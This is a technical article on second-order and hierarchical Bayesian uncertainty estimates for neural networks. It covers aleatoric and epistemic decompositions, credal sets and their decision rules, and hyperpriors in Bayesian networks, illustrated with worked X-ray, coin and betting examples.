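# Uncertainty about uncertainty estimates in neural networks: hierarchical Bayesian and second-order methods

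## First-order and second-order uncertainty

A neural network that classifies images or patient records usually outputs a probability for each possible answer. Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that studies how far these probabilities can be trusted. One branch of it also estimates how far each probability may be from the true one, using Bayesian neural networks, groups of networks trained separately on the same task, or single networks with extra outputs. This estimate is useful because a probability near one half can mean either that the outcome is close to a coin toss or that the network has learned too little about the case. More training data can help only in the latter case.

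### One prediction, two situations

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the difference with a network that predicts from an X-ray scan whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose the network outputs 50% for a scan. The scan itself may be ambiguous, so that half of all doctors would order a cast. Or the scan may be easy for any doctor to read, and the network outputs 50% because it has not learned the feature that separates bones that need a cast from those that do not.

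Suppose 1,000 scans all receive the 50% output, and a different doctor judges each one. If every scan is ambiguous (the ambiguous batch), each answer is a fair coin toss and about 500 doctors answer "cast". If 500 scans plainly need a cast and 500 plainly do not (the mixed batch), 500 doctors answer "cast".

A predictor is *calibrated* when its probabilities agree with the frequencies observed among the inputs that receive the same prediction. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, writes the condition for two outcomes, with h(x) the predicted probability that the outcome Y equals 1, as

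P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p.

In both batches, half of the scans with a 50% prediction lead to the answer "cast", so the network is perfectly calibrated at 50%. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A calibrated predictor may output 50% heads because the coin is fair, or because the predictor does not separate coins with opposite biases. In their definition, a calibrated predictor sorts inputs into groups and outputs the average true probability of each group, and the groups can be very coarse. A network that ignored the scan and always output the overall share of "cast" answers would also be calibrated.

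Collecting more scans does not help either if each scan has only one label and no scan appears twice, because both batches then produce the same even split of labels. Telling them apart requires several independent labels for the same scan, called a k-snapshot.

The batches differ in θ, the true probability that a given scan gets the answer "cast", which in this example is the share of all doctors who would give that answer. In the ambiguous batch, θ is 1/2 for every scan, while in the mixed batch it is 1 for half of the scans and 0 for the rest. A *first-order prediction* is a single probability distribution over outcomes for a given input. With two outcomes, it reduces to one number, which cannot represent this difference. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over first-order predictions, or in this case over the possible values of θ. The correct second-order distribution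 puts all its weight on 1/2 for the ambiguous batch, and half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for the mixed batch.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the randomness in the outcome that remains even for someone who knows θ. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the predictor's lack of knowledge of θ. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the ambiguous batch and entirely epistemic in the mixed batch. Epistemic uncertainty does not depend on how close a prediction is to 50%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure one day that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day estimate it at 20% from little data. The forecaster knows less about the true chance on the second day, even though a 20% forecast sounds more decisive.

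Many authors call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that this holds only for a fixed set of measurements. A second X-ray from another angle might resolve many of the ambiguous scans, but it would change the prediction problem, since θ would then depend on both images.

A second level of uncertainty is needed when the truth is assumed to be a distribution. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) explains that in ordinary supervised learning the learner tries to predict a distribution, so its ignorance is expressed as a distribution over distributions. If the unknown were a single number, such as a physical constant, an ordinary distribution over that number would be enough to express the ignorance.

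Bayesians also read the weights in a second-order distribution as degrees of belief about θ for the one scan at hand, whereas Ahdritz and colleagues read them as the frequencies of different values of θ among all scans with the same output. On the frequency reading, epistemic uncertainty is a property of the predictor, because each scan has only one θ. A better network that separated the two kinds of scan in the mixed batch would have no epistemic uncertainty about either kind. The frequency reading is attractive because data can show the weights to be wrong, at least when repeated labels are available.

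### Beta and Dirichlet distributions

With two outcomes, the usual second-order distribution is the *Beta distribution*. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b) and its variance is ab / [(a+b)²(a+b+1)].

The Beta(1,1) density is flat from 0 to 1, so every value of θ is equally plausible. Beta(100,100) has a narrow peak at 1/2, with about 95% of its probability between 0.43 and 0.57. Both have mean 1/2 and so give the same first-order prediction, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.035. Someone who starts from Beta(1,1) and collects 99 answers of "cast" and 99 of "no cast" for the same scan arrives at Beta(100,100) by Bayes' rule. The sum of the parameters is therefore called a "pseudo-count". *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and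 colleagues, 2024) lists it as a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification, with a larger count meaning less uncertainty.

When both parameters are below 1, the Beta density is U-shaped. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1, which is close to the correct answer for the mixed batch. But no Beta distribution has peaks at both 0.3 and 0.7, which a batch with two sorts of moderately unclear scans would require.

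The *Dirichlet distribution* extends the Beta to any number of classes, with one positive parameter per class. The mean probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum gives a sharper distribution. For three classes, the possible first-order predictions form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use this triangle to describe how they want a network to behave. A familiar and clear input should produce a sharp peak at a corner, and a familiar input on which the classes overlap should produce a sharp peak at the centre. For an input unlike anything in the training data, the distribution should be flat over the whole triangle, as it is when every parameter equals 1.

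### Splitting the total

Two standard formulas divide the total uncertainty of a second-order distribution into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) is an early source that gives both formulas for Bayesian neural networks.

The variance version rests on the *law of total variance*. Let Y be 1 for "cast" and 0 otherwise, and let m be the mean of θ. Then

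Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The left side is the total variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals m(1 − m). When θ is known, the outcome has variance θ(1 − θ), so the first term on the right is the average variance that remains once θ is known, the aleatoric part. The variance of θ is the epistemic part. The two parts add up to the total because E[θ(1 − θ)] is m − E[θ²] and Var(θ) is E[θ²] − m², which sum to m − m².

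In the ambiguous batch, θ is always 1/2, so the aleatoric part is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the epistemic part is 0. In the mixed batch, θ(1 − θ) is 0 for every scan, so the aleatoric part is 0. Each θ is 1/2 away from the mean, so the epistemic part is (1/2)² = 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both batches. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, obtain the same epistemic values with two sets of drawings. One set consists of figures that viewers see equally often as a vase or as two faces, and the other mixes clear vases with clear faces.

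The entropy version measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* H of a distribution is −Σ p log₂ p over its outcomes, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The total entropy then splits as

H(mean prediction) = E[H(θ)] + I(Y; θ),

where the expected entropy E[H(θ)] is the aleatoric part. The *mutual information* I(Y; θ), the amount that knowledge of θ would reveal about the outcome on average, is the epistemic part. In the table every row has the same mean, 1/2, and therefore the same totals of 0.25 and 1 bit.

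| Second-order distribution | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 1/2 (ambiguous batch) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 (mixed batch) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on 0.3, half on 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

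The two versions agree at the extremes and differ somewhat in between. For the row with 0.3 and 0.7, the epistemic share is 16% by variance and 12% by entropy. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) explain both epistemic measures as avoidable loss. The epistemic variance is the average amount by which learning θ would reduce a forecaster's squared error, and the mutual information is the average reduction in logarithmic loss. In the mixed batch, a forecaster who must answer 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 on every scan, which learning θ would reduce to zero. In the ambiguous batch, learning θ would not reduce the error. For more than two classes, Sale and colleagues apply the variance formula to each class separately and add up the results.

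Researchers dispute how well either formula captures epistemic uncertainty. A simpler problem is that both formulas hold exactly for any second-order distribution a network outputs, even a wrong one. A network that output Beta(100,100) for every scan in the mixed batch would attribute more than 99% of the variance to ambiguity in the scans, even though none of the scans is ambiguous.

### Where second-order distributions come from

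A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights. Training updates this distribution from a prior to a posterior, and each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives one first-order prediction. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Its second-order distribution gives equal weight to each network's prediction. *Evidential deep learning* trains one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution directly, most often a Beta or a Dirichlet.

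For an ensemble, the expectations in the formulas become averages over the networks. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets this out for the entropy version. If five networks output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same scan, their mean is 0.5. The average of θ(1 − θ) is 0.17 and the variance of the outputs is 0.08, which again add up to 0.25.

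Some methods output a *credal set*, which is a set of plausible probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) classify credal sets as second-order predictions too in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods.

### Terms that overlap

Researchers use different terms for nearly the same things. Ahdritz and colleagues use "higher-order predictor" for the model and "mixture" for its output, while Sale and colleagues use "second-order predictor" and "second-order distribution". The text below uses "second-order".

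The word "order" has a different meaning in calibration. *Second-order calibration*, as Johnson and colleagues define it, requires a calibrated mean prediction and correct estimates of how the true probabilities vary, and covary between classes, among inputs that the model does not distinguish. *Higher-order calibration* requires the whole second-order distribution to match the actual distribution of true probabilities among those inputs. Suppose a network outputs Beta(1,1) for a group in which θ is 0.21 for half of the inputs and 0.79 for the other half. The mean and variance are correct to within rounding, so the network counts as second-order calibrated, but it is not higher-order calibrated because Beta(1,1) is uniform and the true probabilities take only two values. Hoarau's "epistemic calibration" is a different and weaker condition. It requires that, among inputs with the same second-order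 distribution, the outcome frequency equal that distribution's mean. A network that put all its weight on θ = 1/2 for every scan would satisfy it in the mixed batch, even though the network's epistemic variance would be 0 and the true epistemic variance is 1/4.

Malinin and Gales introduced the term "distributional uncertainty" for uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test data, which they distinguished from uncertainty about the network's weights. A follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), treats "distributional", "knowledge" and "epistemic" uncertainty as synonyms. Below, "epistemic" covers uncertainty from scarce data, a poor fit or an unfamiliar input.

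"Meta-uncertainty" is the most loosely used of the terms. Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner (2022), in *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison*, apply it to posterior model probabilities, the probabilities assigned to rival models after seeing data. These probabilities measure uncertainty, but with finite data they are uncertain themselves. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), the term means an agent's doubt about the reliability of its own prior beliefs, and in the philosophical paper *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023), it means doubt about the model behind a piece of statistical evidence in court. Below, it means uncertainty about a quantity that is itself an uncertainty estimate, such as a variance or a posterior model probability, which is closest to Schmitt and colleagues' usage.

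## When uncertainty about a probability changes a decision

Uncertainty about a probability can change several kinds of decision that users of neural networks often face, but it should not change a single choice made with no chance to learn more. For example, Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) give the same first-order prediction, so someone making such a choice should act the same way under both. Critics of higher-order probabilities have argued from this since the 1950s that the second level is unnecessary, but their argument fails for those other kinds of decision.

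### The collapse argument

Suppose a second-order distribution gives weight q_i to the first-order distribution P_i, and an act A has utility U(A, w) when the outcome is w. The expected utility of A is

Σ_i q_i Σ_w P_i(w) U(A, w) = Σ_w [Σ_i q_i P_i(w)] U(A, w).

The expression in square brackets is the mean prediction. Two second-order distributions with the same mean therefore give every act the same expected utility, and the extra level cannot change the choice. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 1987) makes the argument in this form. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) gives an earlier version and credits it to Max Woodbury. Savage calls the mean a "composite" probability and objects that it would simply take over the role of the original single number.

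Kyburg also answers the complaint that the two levels are different kinds of thing and so shouldn't be multiplied. His answer can be illustrated with an even-money bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. Each P_i lists the long-run frequencies of the six faces under one way of loading the die, and q_i is the degree of belief that the die is loaded that way. The payoff depends on the tenth roll, not the long run, so knowing the loading helps the bettor only by fixing how strongly to believe that this roll will be a two. The frequency therefore acts as a degree of belief in the bet, and can be multiplied by q_i.

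Yes-or-no medical decisions follow the same logic. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) uses the standard rule of treating a patient when the predicted probability of disease exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the loss from a needless treatment and C_FN the loss from a missed disease. If the loss from a missed disease is nine times as large, the threshold is 10%. A patient with a 50% prediction should then get the treatment, however wide the distribution around that 50%.

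### Two coins with the same odds

The two distributions come apart once there is more than one toss. Let θ be a coin's chance of heads, with mean m. By Bayes' rule, one observed head turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, and Beta(100,100) into Beta(101,100), with mean 101/201, or 0.5025. In general,

P(heads, after one head) = m + Var(θ)/m, and P(two heads running) = m² + Var(θ).

Both depend on the epistemic variance. The chance of two heads running is 1/3 under Beta(1,1) and 0.251 under Beta(100,100).

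Suppose a player calls the next toss, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Without further information, either call has an expected value of zero. A player who can watch one toss first should call whichever side came up. Under Beta(1,1), this call wins with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 2/3 − 1/3, or 33 cents. Under Beta(100,100), it is 101/201 − 100/201, or half a cent. If watching the toss costs five cents, the player should pay for it only under Beta(1,1).

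| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of heads after one observed head | 0.667 | 0.5025 |
| Chance of two heads running | 0.333 | 0.251 |
| Value of watching one toss before the $1 bet | $0.33 | $0.005 |
| Value of learning θ exactly before the $1 bet | $0.50 | $0.056 |
| Standard deviation of the number of heads in 100 tosses | 29 | 6.1 |

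Information has value only if it could change the choice. Suppose the player may only bet on heads or decline, and a $1 bet earns a profit of $5 if the coin lands heads. Under a Beta(1,1) prior, the chance of heads after seeing one tail is 1/3, so the expected gain from betting is $1 and the player should still bet. Watching one toss is therefore worth nothing, although the epistemic variance is as large as before.

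Savage shows that when the order of the tosses carries no information, a person regards past tosses as irrelevant to future ones if and only if their distribution over θ puts all its weight on one value. He also shows that if the distribution gives no weight to some range of θ, no amount of evidence can move weight into that range. An overconfident second-order distribution therefore makes later learning too slow or stops it.

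### Shared risks and decisions to defer

The last row of the table covers outcomes that share one unknown probability. Under Beta(1,1), every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of at least 80 heads in 100 flips is 21/101, or about 21%. Under Beta(100,100), it is less than one in a million. Likewise, for a lender with 100 similar loans, the expected number of defaults depends only on the mean default rate, but the chance of very many defaults also depends on how uncertain that rate is.

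Some decisions to abstain also depend only on the overall predictive distribution. Schneider and colleagues analyse a model that predicts a number under squared error and can abstain for a fixed penalty λ. The best policy is to predict the mean when the predictive variance is at most λ and abstain otherwise. Predictive variance is the total variance, so this rule would treat the ambiguous and mixed batches in the X-ray example alike.

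The epistemic part matters when the benefit of deferring varies from case to case. Suppose the network can pass a scan to an expert who knows θ, at a penalty of λ. Since Var(θ) is the expected reduction in squared error from learning θ, the network should defer exactly when Var(θ) exceeds λ. For any λ between 0 and 1/4, it should defer every scan in the mixed batch and none in the ambiguous batch.

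Benchmarks of *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when its estimated uncertainty is low enough, differ in the type of uncertainty they use. Hofman and colleagues reject inputs with high total uncertainty, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, refer inputs with high epistemic uncertainty to an expert. The two rules suit different penalties for deferring, which is one reason to compare their results cautiously.

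### What a probability of a probability means

We observe the result of a toss but not its probability, so it is unclear what evidence could bear on a statement about θ. Savage adopts the statistician Bruno de Finetti's answer that the distribution over θ describes what a person expects the share of heads to be in a very long run of tosses. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), Pearl offers an interpretation that also covers events that happen only once. On this interpretation, a person is unsure of a probability when they know of contingencies that may well be true and would change it substantially.

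Pearl's example is a coin made in a dishonest gambler's basement. The coin has a 0.8 chance of being fair, a 0.1 chance of being loaded so that the probability of heads is 0.6, and a 0.1 chance of being loaded so that it is 0.4. The probability of heads therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.002. For an ordinary coin, the mean is the same but the variance is almost zero, because loading is so unlikely. In another example, a football team's chance of winning depends on a star player's suspension, the state of the pitch and a promised bonus. The overall chance is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.078. News that the star will play and a forecast of a wet pitch together raise the chance to 0.556 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.063.

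The spread depends on which contingencies count. They could include the coin's exact position and momentum as it leaves the hand, and the probability of heads would then vary between 0 and 1. Pearl excludes such details because nobody could use them in ordinary coin tossing. He also excludes consequences of the event, such as the ringing of a hidden bell that rings only on heads, because they give no reason to doubt that the chance of heads is 1/2. An epistemic variance therefore means little without a statement of what one might learn, which for most Bayesian neural networks is the correct weights.

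Pearl and Kyburg both conclude that higher-order probabilities contribute nothing new. They reject a separate theory or notation because an ordinary joint distribution over contingencies and outcomes already contains the variance. According to *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), they hold that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model. This does not help someone using a network that outputs only the mean, because the mean alone does not determine the variance.

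### The regress objection

If a probability needs an error bar, the error bar seems to need one as well. Savage thought this would lead to an endless hierarchy that would be hard to interpret and would make the theory less realistic. The collapse argument suggests a reply, which is that an added level can be averaged out. Suppose someone is unsure whether Beta(1,1) or Beta(100,100) is the right distribution for θ, a coin's chance of heads, and gives each a weight of one half. Averaging the two produces a single distribution over θ, under which the probability of heads on the next toss, after one head, is 0.585. Someone who started from that averaged distribution would make the same predictions about this coin after any sequence of tosses.

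A third level thus adds nothing for one coin, just as a second level adds nothing for one toss. It matters for several coins from the same mint, because tosses of one coin then carry information about the others. Hierarchical Bayesian neural networks use priors on priors in this way.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that the original proposition can have a definite probability even if the hierarchy is endless. Savage had accepted that a workable theory would need such a limit, but saw it as another case of the collapse. I. J. Good, a pioneer of hierarchical Bayesian methods, took a more practical view in *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980). He argued that probabilities become vaguer at higher levels, but that their vagueness matters less. The philosopher Isaac Levi had joked that Good would go on adding levels "until he gets tired". Good replied that he stops when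 he expects another level to bring too little benefit to justify the extra effort.

Morris DeGroot's comment in the same volume supports Good. DeGroot and Prem Goel had shown that, by several standard measures, observations are expected to reduce uncertainty less at each higher level of a hierarchy. Tom Leonard was less convinced and pointed to models of category frequencies in which a tiny change in the tail of the top-level prior can substantially alter the conclusions. Good's stopping rule is sensible, but the analyst has to check it by varying the top-level prior.

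### Reporting a set of probabilities

Other critics agree that a single number is not enough but think that a second-order distribution assumes too much. Beta(1,1) implies a chance of exactly 1/3 for two heads in a row and a 10% chance that θ is below 0.1. Somebody who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for either figure. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, make a similar complaint about probability theory, which requires probabilities to sum to 1 even when knowledge is missing. They use *possibility theory*, which requires only that the highest plausibility be 1, so a plausibility of 1 for every hypothesis represents total ignorance.

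The better-known alternative is the credal set, a set of probability distributions, which Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed at length. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) requires the set to be closed and convex. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Francisco Girón and Sixto Ríos, in the volume edited by Bernardo and colleagues, dropped the Bayesian assumption that a person can compare every pair of acts, kept the other axioms, and obtained a set of distributions rather than one.

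Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave a well-known example in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). A bettor gives each player in three tennis matches a 50% chance of winning. She knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, she knows nothing about the players in the second, and she knows that one player in the third is far better but not which. Under the collapse argument, all three bets are equivalent. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think that she may reasonably prefer to bet on the first match, which she knows well.

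Using a credal set still requires choosing which priors to include. If the set contains every possible prior, no finite number of tosses will narrow it, because some priors in it are strong enough to barely change whatever the tosses show. Walley therefore proposed limiting the strength of the priors. One version uses all Beta priors whose parameters sum to 2. The probability of heads then starts anywhere between 0 and 1, lies between 1/3 and 1 after one head, and lies between 0.495 and 0.505 after 99 heads and 99 tails. The sum of 2 is also a choice, and the endpoints of an interval are as exact as any single probability, so credal sets do not escape the regress. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) extends them to second, third and higher orders.

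### Deciding with a credal set

Expected utility now has a range, so choosing an action requires a further rule. Suppose the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A $1 bet on either side at even money has an expected value between −$0.20 and $0.20, and declining to bet costs $0.05.

| Rule | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a second-order distribution of mean 1/2 | Heads or tails |
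| Levi: the act must be best under at least one distribution in the set | Heads or tails |
| Walley: reject an act only if another is better under every distribution in the set | Heads, tails or declining |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin: choose the act with the best worst case | Declining |

The table assumes that the bettor cannot pick a side at random. Tossing a separate fair coin to choose the side would have an expected value of zero under every distribution in the set, which is better than paying the fee.

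One drawback of this approach is indecision, since Walley's rule excludes no option here. Caution can also mean missing a sure gain, as Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose each bet now wins $1.10 or loses $1, and declining is free. A worst-case bettor who considers the two bets separately refuses both, because each has a worst-case expected value of −$0.16. Taking both would have earned a certain 10 cents.

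A stranger drawback is *dilation*, in which new information makes a probability less precise whatever it turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). For example, suppose a friend knows the result of a fair coin toss and whether an unrelated event happened, where the event's probability q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The friend reports only whether the two results match, meaning that the coin showed heads and the event happened, or the coin showed tails and it did not. The probability of heads is q after a match and 1 − q after a mismatch, so either report widens it from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. A worst-case bettor would have accepted the $1.10 bet on heads before the report but must refuse it afterwards, and so would pay to avoid hearing the report. A bettor who maximises expected utility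 never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

Defenders can reply that a single number would overstate what the bettor knows about how the report bears on the coin. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, criticises the main arguments that rational belief must be a single probability distribution. Even so, dilation is a serious drawback for a system that has to decide whether to order another test, because the worst-case rule can lead it to refuse a free one.

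### Credal predictions from neural networks

Wang and colleagues turn any ensemble or Bayesian neural network into a credal predictor. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probability among the sampled predictions, and they keep every probability vector within these bounds. The resulting set depends only on the most extreme predictions, so adding networks to an ensemble can widen the set but can't narrow it. For example, five networks that output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a class give the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. One hundred networks would give the same interval if 98 output 0.5 and the other two output 0.1 and 0.9, although the variance of the outputs would fall from 0.08 to 0.003.

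Wang and colleagues derived credal sets and second-order distributions from the same predictions, so differences in accuracy did not affect the comparison. Across 14 benchmarks and six underlying models, neither representation performed better under every measure of uncertainty.

Other methods build the set during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes networks that directly output a lower and an upper probability for each class, and credal Bayesian networks, which use credal sets for the weights as well as the predictions. Credal Bayesian networks need about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which severely limits their use.

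*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) shifts a trained classifier's *logits*, the scores from which the class probabilities are computed, without retraining it. It keeps the resulting predictions that lower the training likelihood by no more than a chosen fraction. For a coin with probability θ of heads, keeping every θ with at least 15% of the highest likelihood gives a range from 0.15 to 1 after a single head, and from about 0.43 to 0.57 after 99 heads and 99 tails. The method needs only the logits, so it works with large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables.

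These classifiers learn from labels that each name exactly one class. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) points out that earlier neural credal predictors all assume such labels, even though an annotator may be unable to choose a single class.

For numerical predictions, *CREDO* (2026) combines a credal set with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to adjust intervals so that they contain a chosen share of new outcomes. It splits each interval into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part and a correction from the held-out data, so a user can see why an interval is wide. The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs and does not ensure that the credal set for any particular input contains the true distribution.

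## Hierarchical Bayesian neural networks and meta-uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights, and the modeller must choose its width. A narrow prior favours small weights and smooth functions and gives narrow error bars where training data are scarce, while a wide prior allows abrupt changes and gives wide error bars. A hierarchical Bayesian network treats the width as unknown and gives it a prior of its own, called a *hyperprior*. Because the weights share this unknown width, each one carries information about the others.

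### Three levels

Suppose a network f(x, w) with weights w predicts a number y from an input x. The hierarchy has three levels:

- Data given weights: y is f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- Weights given a scale: each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ².
- Scale given a hyperprior: τ² has its own distribution, often an inverse-gamma distribution, which means that 1/τ² follows a gamma distribution.

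If τ is fixed, the most probable weights minimise the squared error plus a penalty proportional to Σw²/τ². Engineers call this penalty *weight decay*, so choosing the prior width τ sets its strength.

Social scientists use the same structure for nested data, such as pupils within schools. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Elsemüller, Schnuerch and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a compromise between analysing each group separately and merging all the groups. Estimates from small groups move towards the overall pattern, which makes them more stable.

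For a new input x* and training data D, the hierarchical network predicts

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D, τ) p(τ | D) dw dτ.

The last factor is the probability of each scale after training. The middle factor gives the plausible weights under that scale, and p(y* | x*, w) adds the noise. Using the law of total variance twice gives

Var(y*) = σ² + E[Var(f | τ)] + Var(E[f | τ]),

where f is the network's output at x* and all terms are conditional on D. The noise variance σ² is aleatoric. The other two terms are epistemic: the average doubt about f once the scale is known, and the disagreement between scales.

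For example, suppose σ² is 1 and two scales are equally plausible after training. Under the smaller scale, f has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and under the larger it has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The three terms are 1, 1.25 and 0.25, for a total variance of 2.5. Using only the smaller scale would give a total variance of 1.25, and using only the larger would give 3.25.

### An uncertain variance

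The noise variance can have a hyperprior too. This is the simplest case of meta-uncertainty. Suppose an outcome y is Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown variance v, and v has an inverse-gamma(2,2) distribution. The average of v is 2, but about 95% of its probability is spread between 0.36 and 8.3. Averaging the Gaussian density over v gives

p(y) ∝ ∫ v^(−7/2) exp(−(2 + y²/2)/v) dv ∝ (1 + y²/4)^(−5/2),

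which is a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Its variance is also 2, so doubt about v leaves the total variance unchanged and alters only the shape of the distribution.

| Central interval | Variance fixed at 2 | Variance uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.95 | ±0.74 |
| 95% | ±2.77 | ±2.78 |
| 99% | ±3.64 | ±4.60 |
| 99.9% | ±4.65 | ±8.61 |

The two columns are nearly equal at 95%, so someone who checked only 95% intervals would notice no difference. They diverge quickly further out. An outcome beyond ±5 has a probability of 0.75% under the Student t but only 0.04% if the variance is fixed at 2.

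Fixing the variance v at its most probable value can be worse than fixing it at its average. On a logarithmic scale, the most probable value of v is 1. Fixing v there gives a nominal 99% interval of ±2.58, which would contain the outcome only about 94% of the time.

By the collapse argument, the Student t is enough for a decision about a single outcome, but the spread of v matters when several outcomes share the same v. After one observed outcome of 5, Bayes' rule raises the average variance from 2 to 9.7, whereas someone who had fixed the variance at 2 would keep it there.

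Perception researchers study a similar problem in people. Zoe Boundy-Singer, Corey Ziemba and Robbe Goris use "meta-uncertainty" to mean the noise in a person's estimate of their own perceptual uncertainty. In their model, confidence depends on the distance between the perceived signal and the decision boundary, divided by this estimate. The noisier the estimate, the less well confidence predicts whether the person's answer is correct.

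The same calculation applies to weights. If each weight has its own variance with an inverse-gamma hyperprior, its overall prior is a Student t. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (Habscheid and Glaubitz, 2026) also lists an exponential hyperprior, which gives a Laplace distribution, and a particular inverse-gamma hyperprior, which gives a Cauchy distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Such priors allow a few very large weights among many small ones.

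Hyperpriors also change the theory of very wide networks. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) reviews Neal's result that a network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, as the layer widens. Most later work on trained networks also fixes the prior variance. An exception is a proof that the limit becomes a Student t process when the variances of the noise and the last hidden layer have an inverse-gamma prior. Surprising outputs then widen the error bars, which in a Gaussian process with fixed variances depend on where the training inputs lie but not on the observed outputs.

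### Fitting the scale or integrating over it

The full integral has no closed form for a neural network. In the early 1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal each developed a way to approximate it. MacKay's *evidence framework*, which builds on work by Stephen Gull, fits a single scale to the data, while Neal's method integrates over the scale by random sampling.

MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, sets out the fitting procedure. For a given τ, the program finds the most probable weights and approximates the posterior around them by a Gaussian. This yields an estimate of the *evidence*, p(D | τ), which is the probability of the training data averaged over all weights that the prior allows. The program then looks for the τ with the highest evidence, which satisfies

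τ² = Σw² / γ.

Here γ is the number of weights that the data determine well. Each direction in weight space adds between 0 and 1 to γ, depending on how strongly the data constrain it compared with the prior. The program alternates between the two steps until the weights and τ settle, then makes predictions with that single τ. In a related paper, MacKay points out that the method needs no validation set and can fit many scales at once.

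MacKay's example uses four manufactured parts with measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true values come from a Gaussian of unknown variance τ². With the framework, τ² is estimated at about 8, and the true value of the part measured at 3.2 is estimated at 2.8 ± 0.9.

Fitting τ discards the spread of p(τ | D). MacKay gives the error in log τ² as roughly √(2/γ), which is about 0.75 here, so values of τ² from about 4 to 17 are plausible. Over this range, the estimate for the part measured at 3.2 moves only between 2.5 and 3.0, well within its error bar, but the standard deviation for a fifth, unmeasured part ranges from 2.0 to 4.1. An input far from a neural network's training data is like the unmeasured part, because predictions there depend heavily on the prior.

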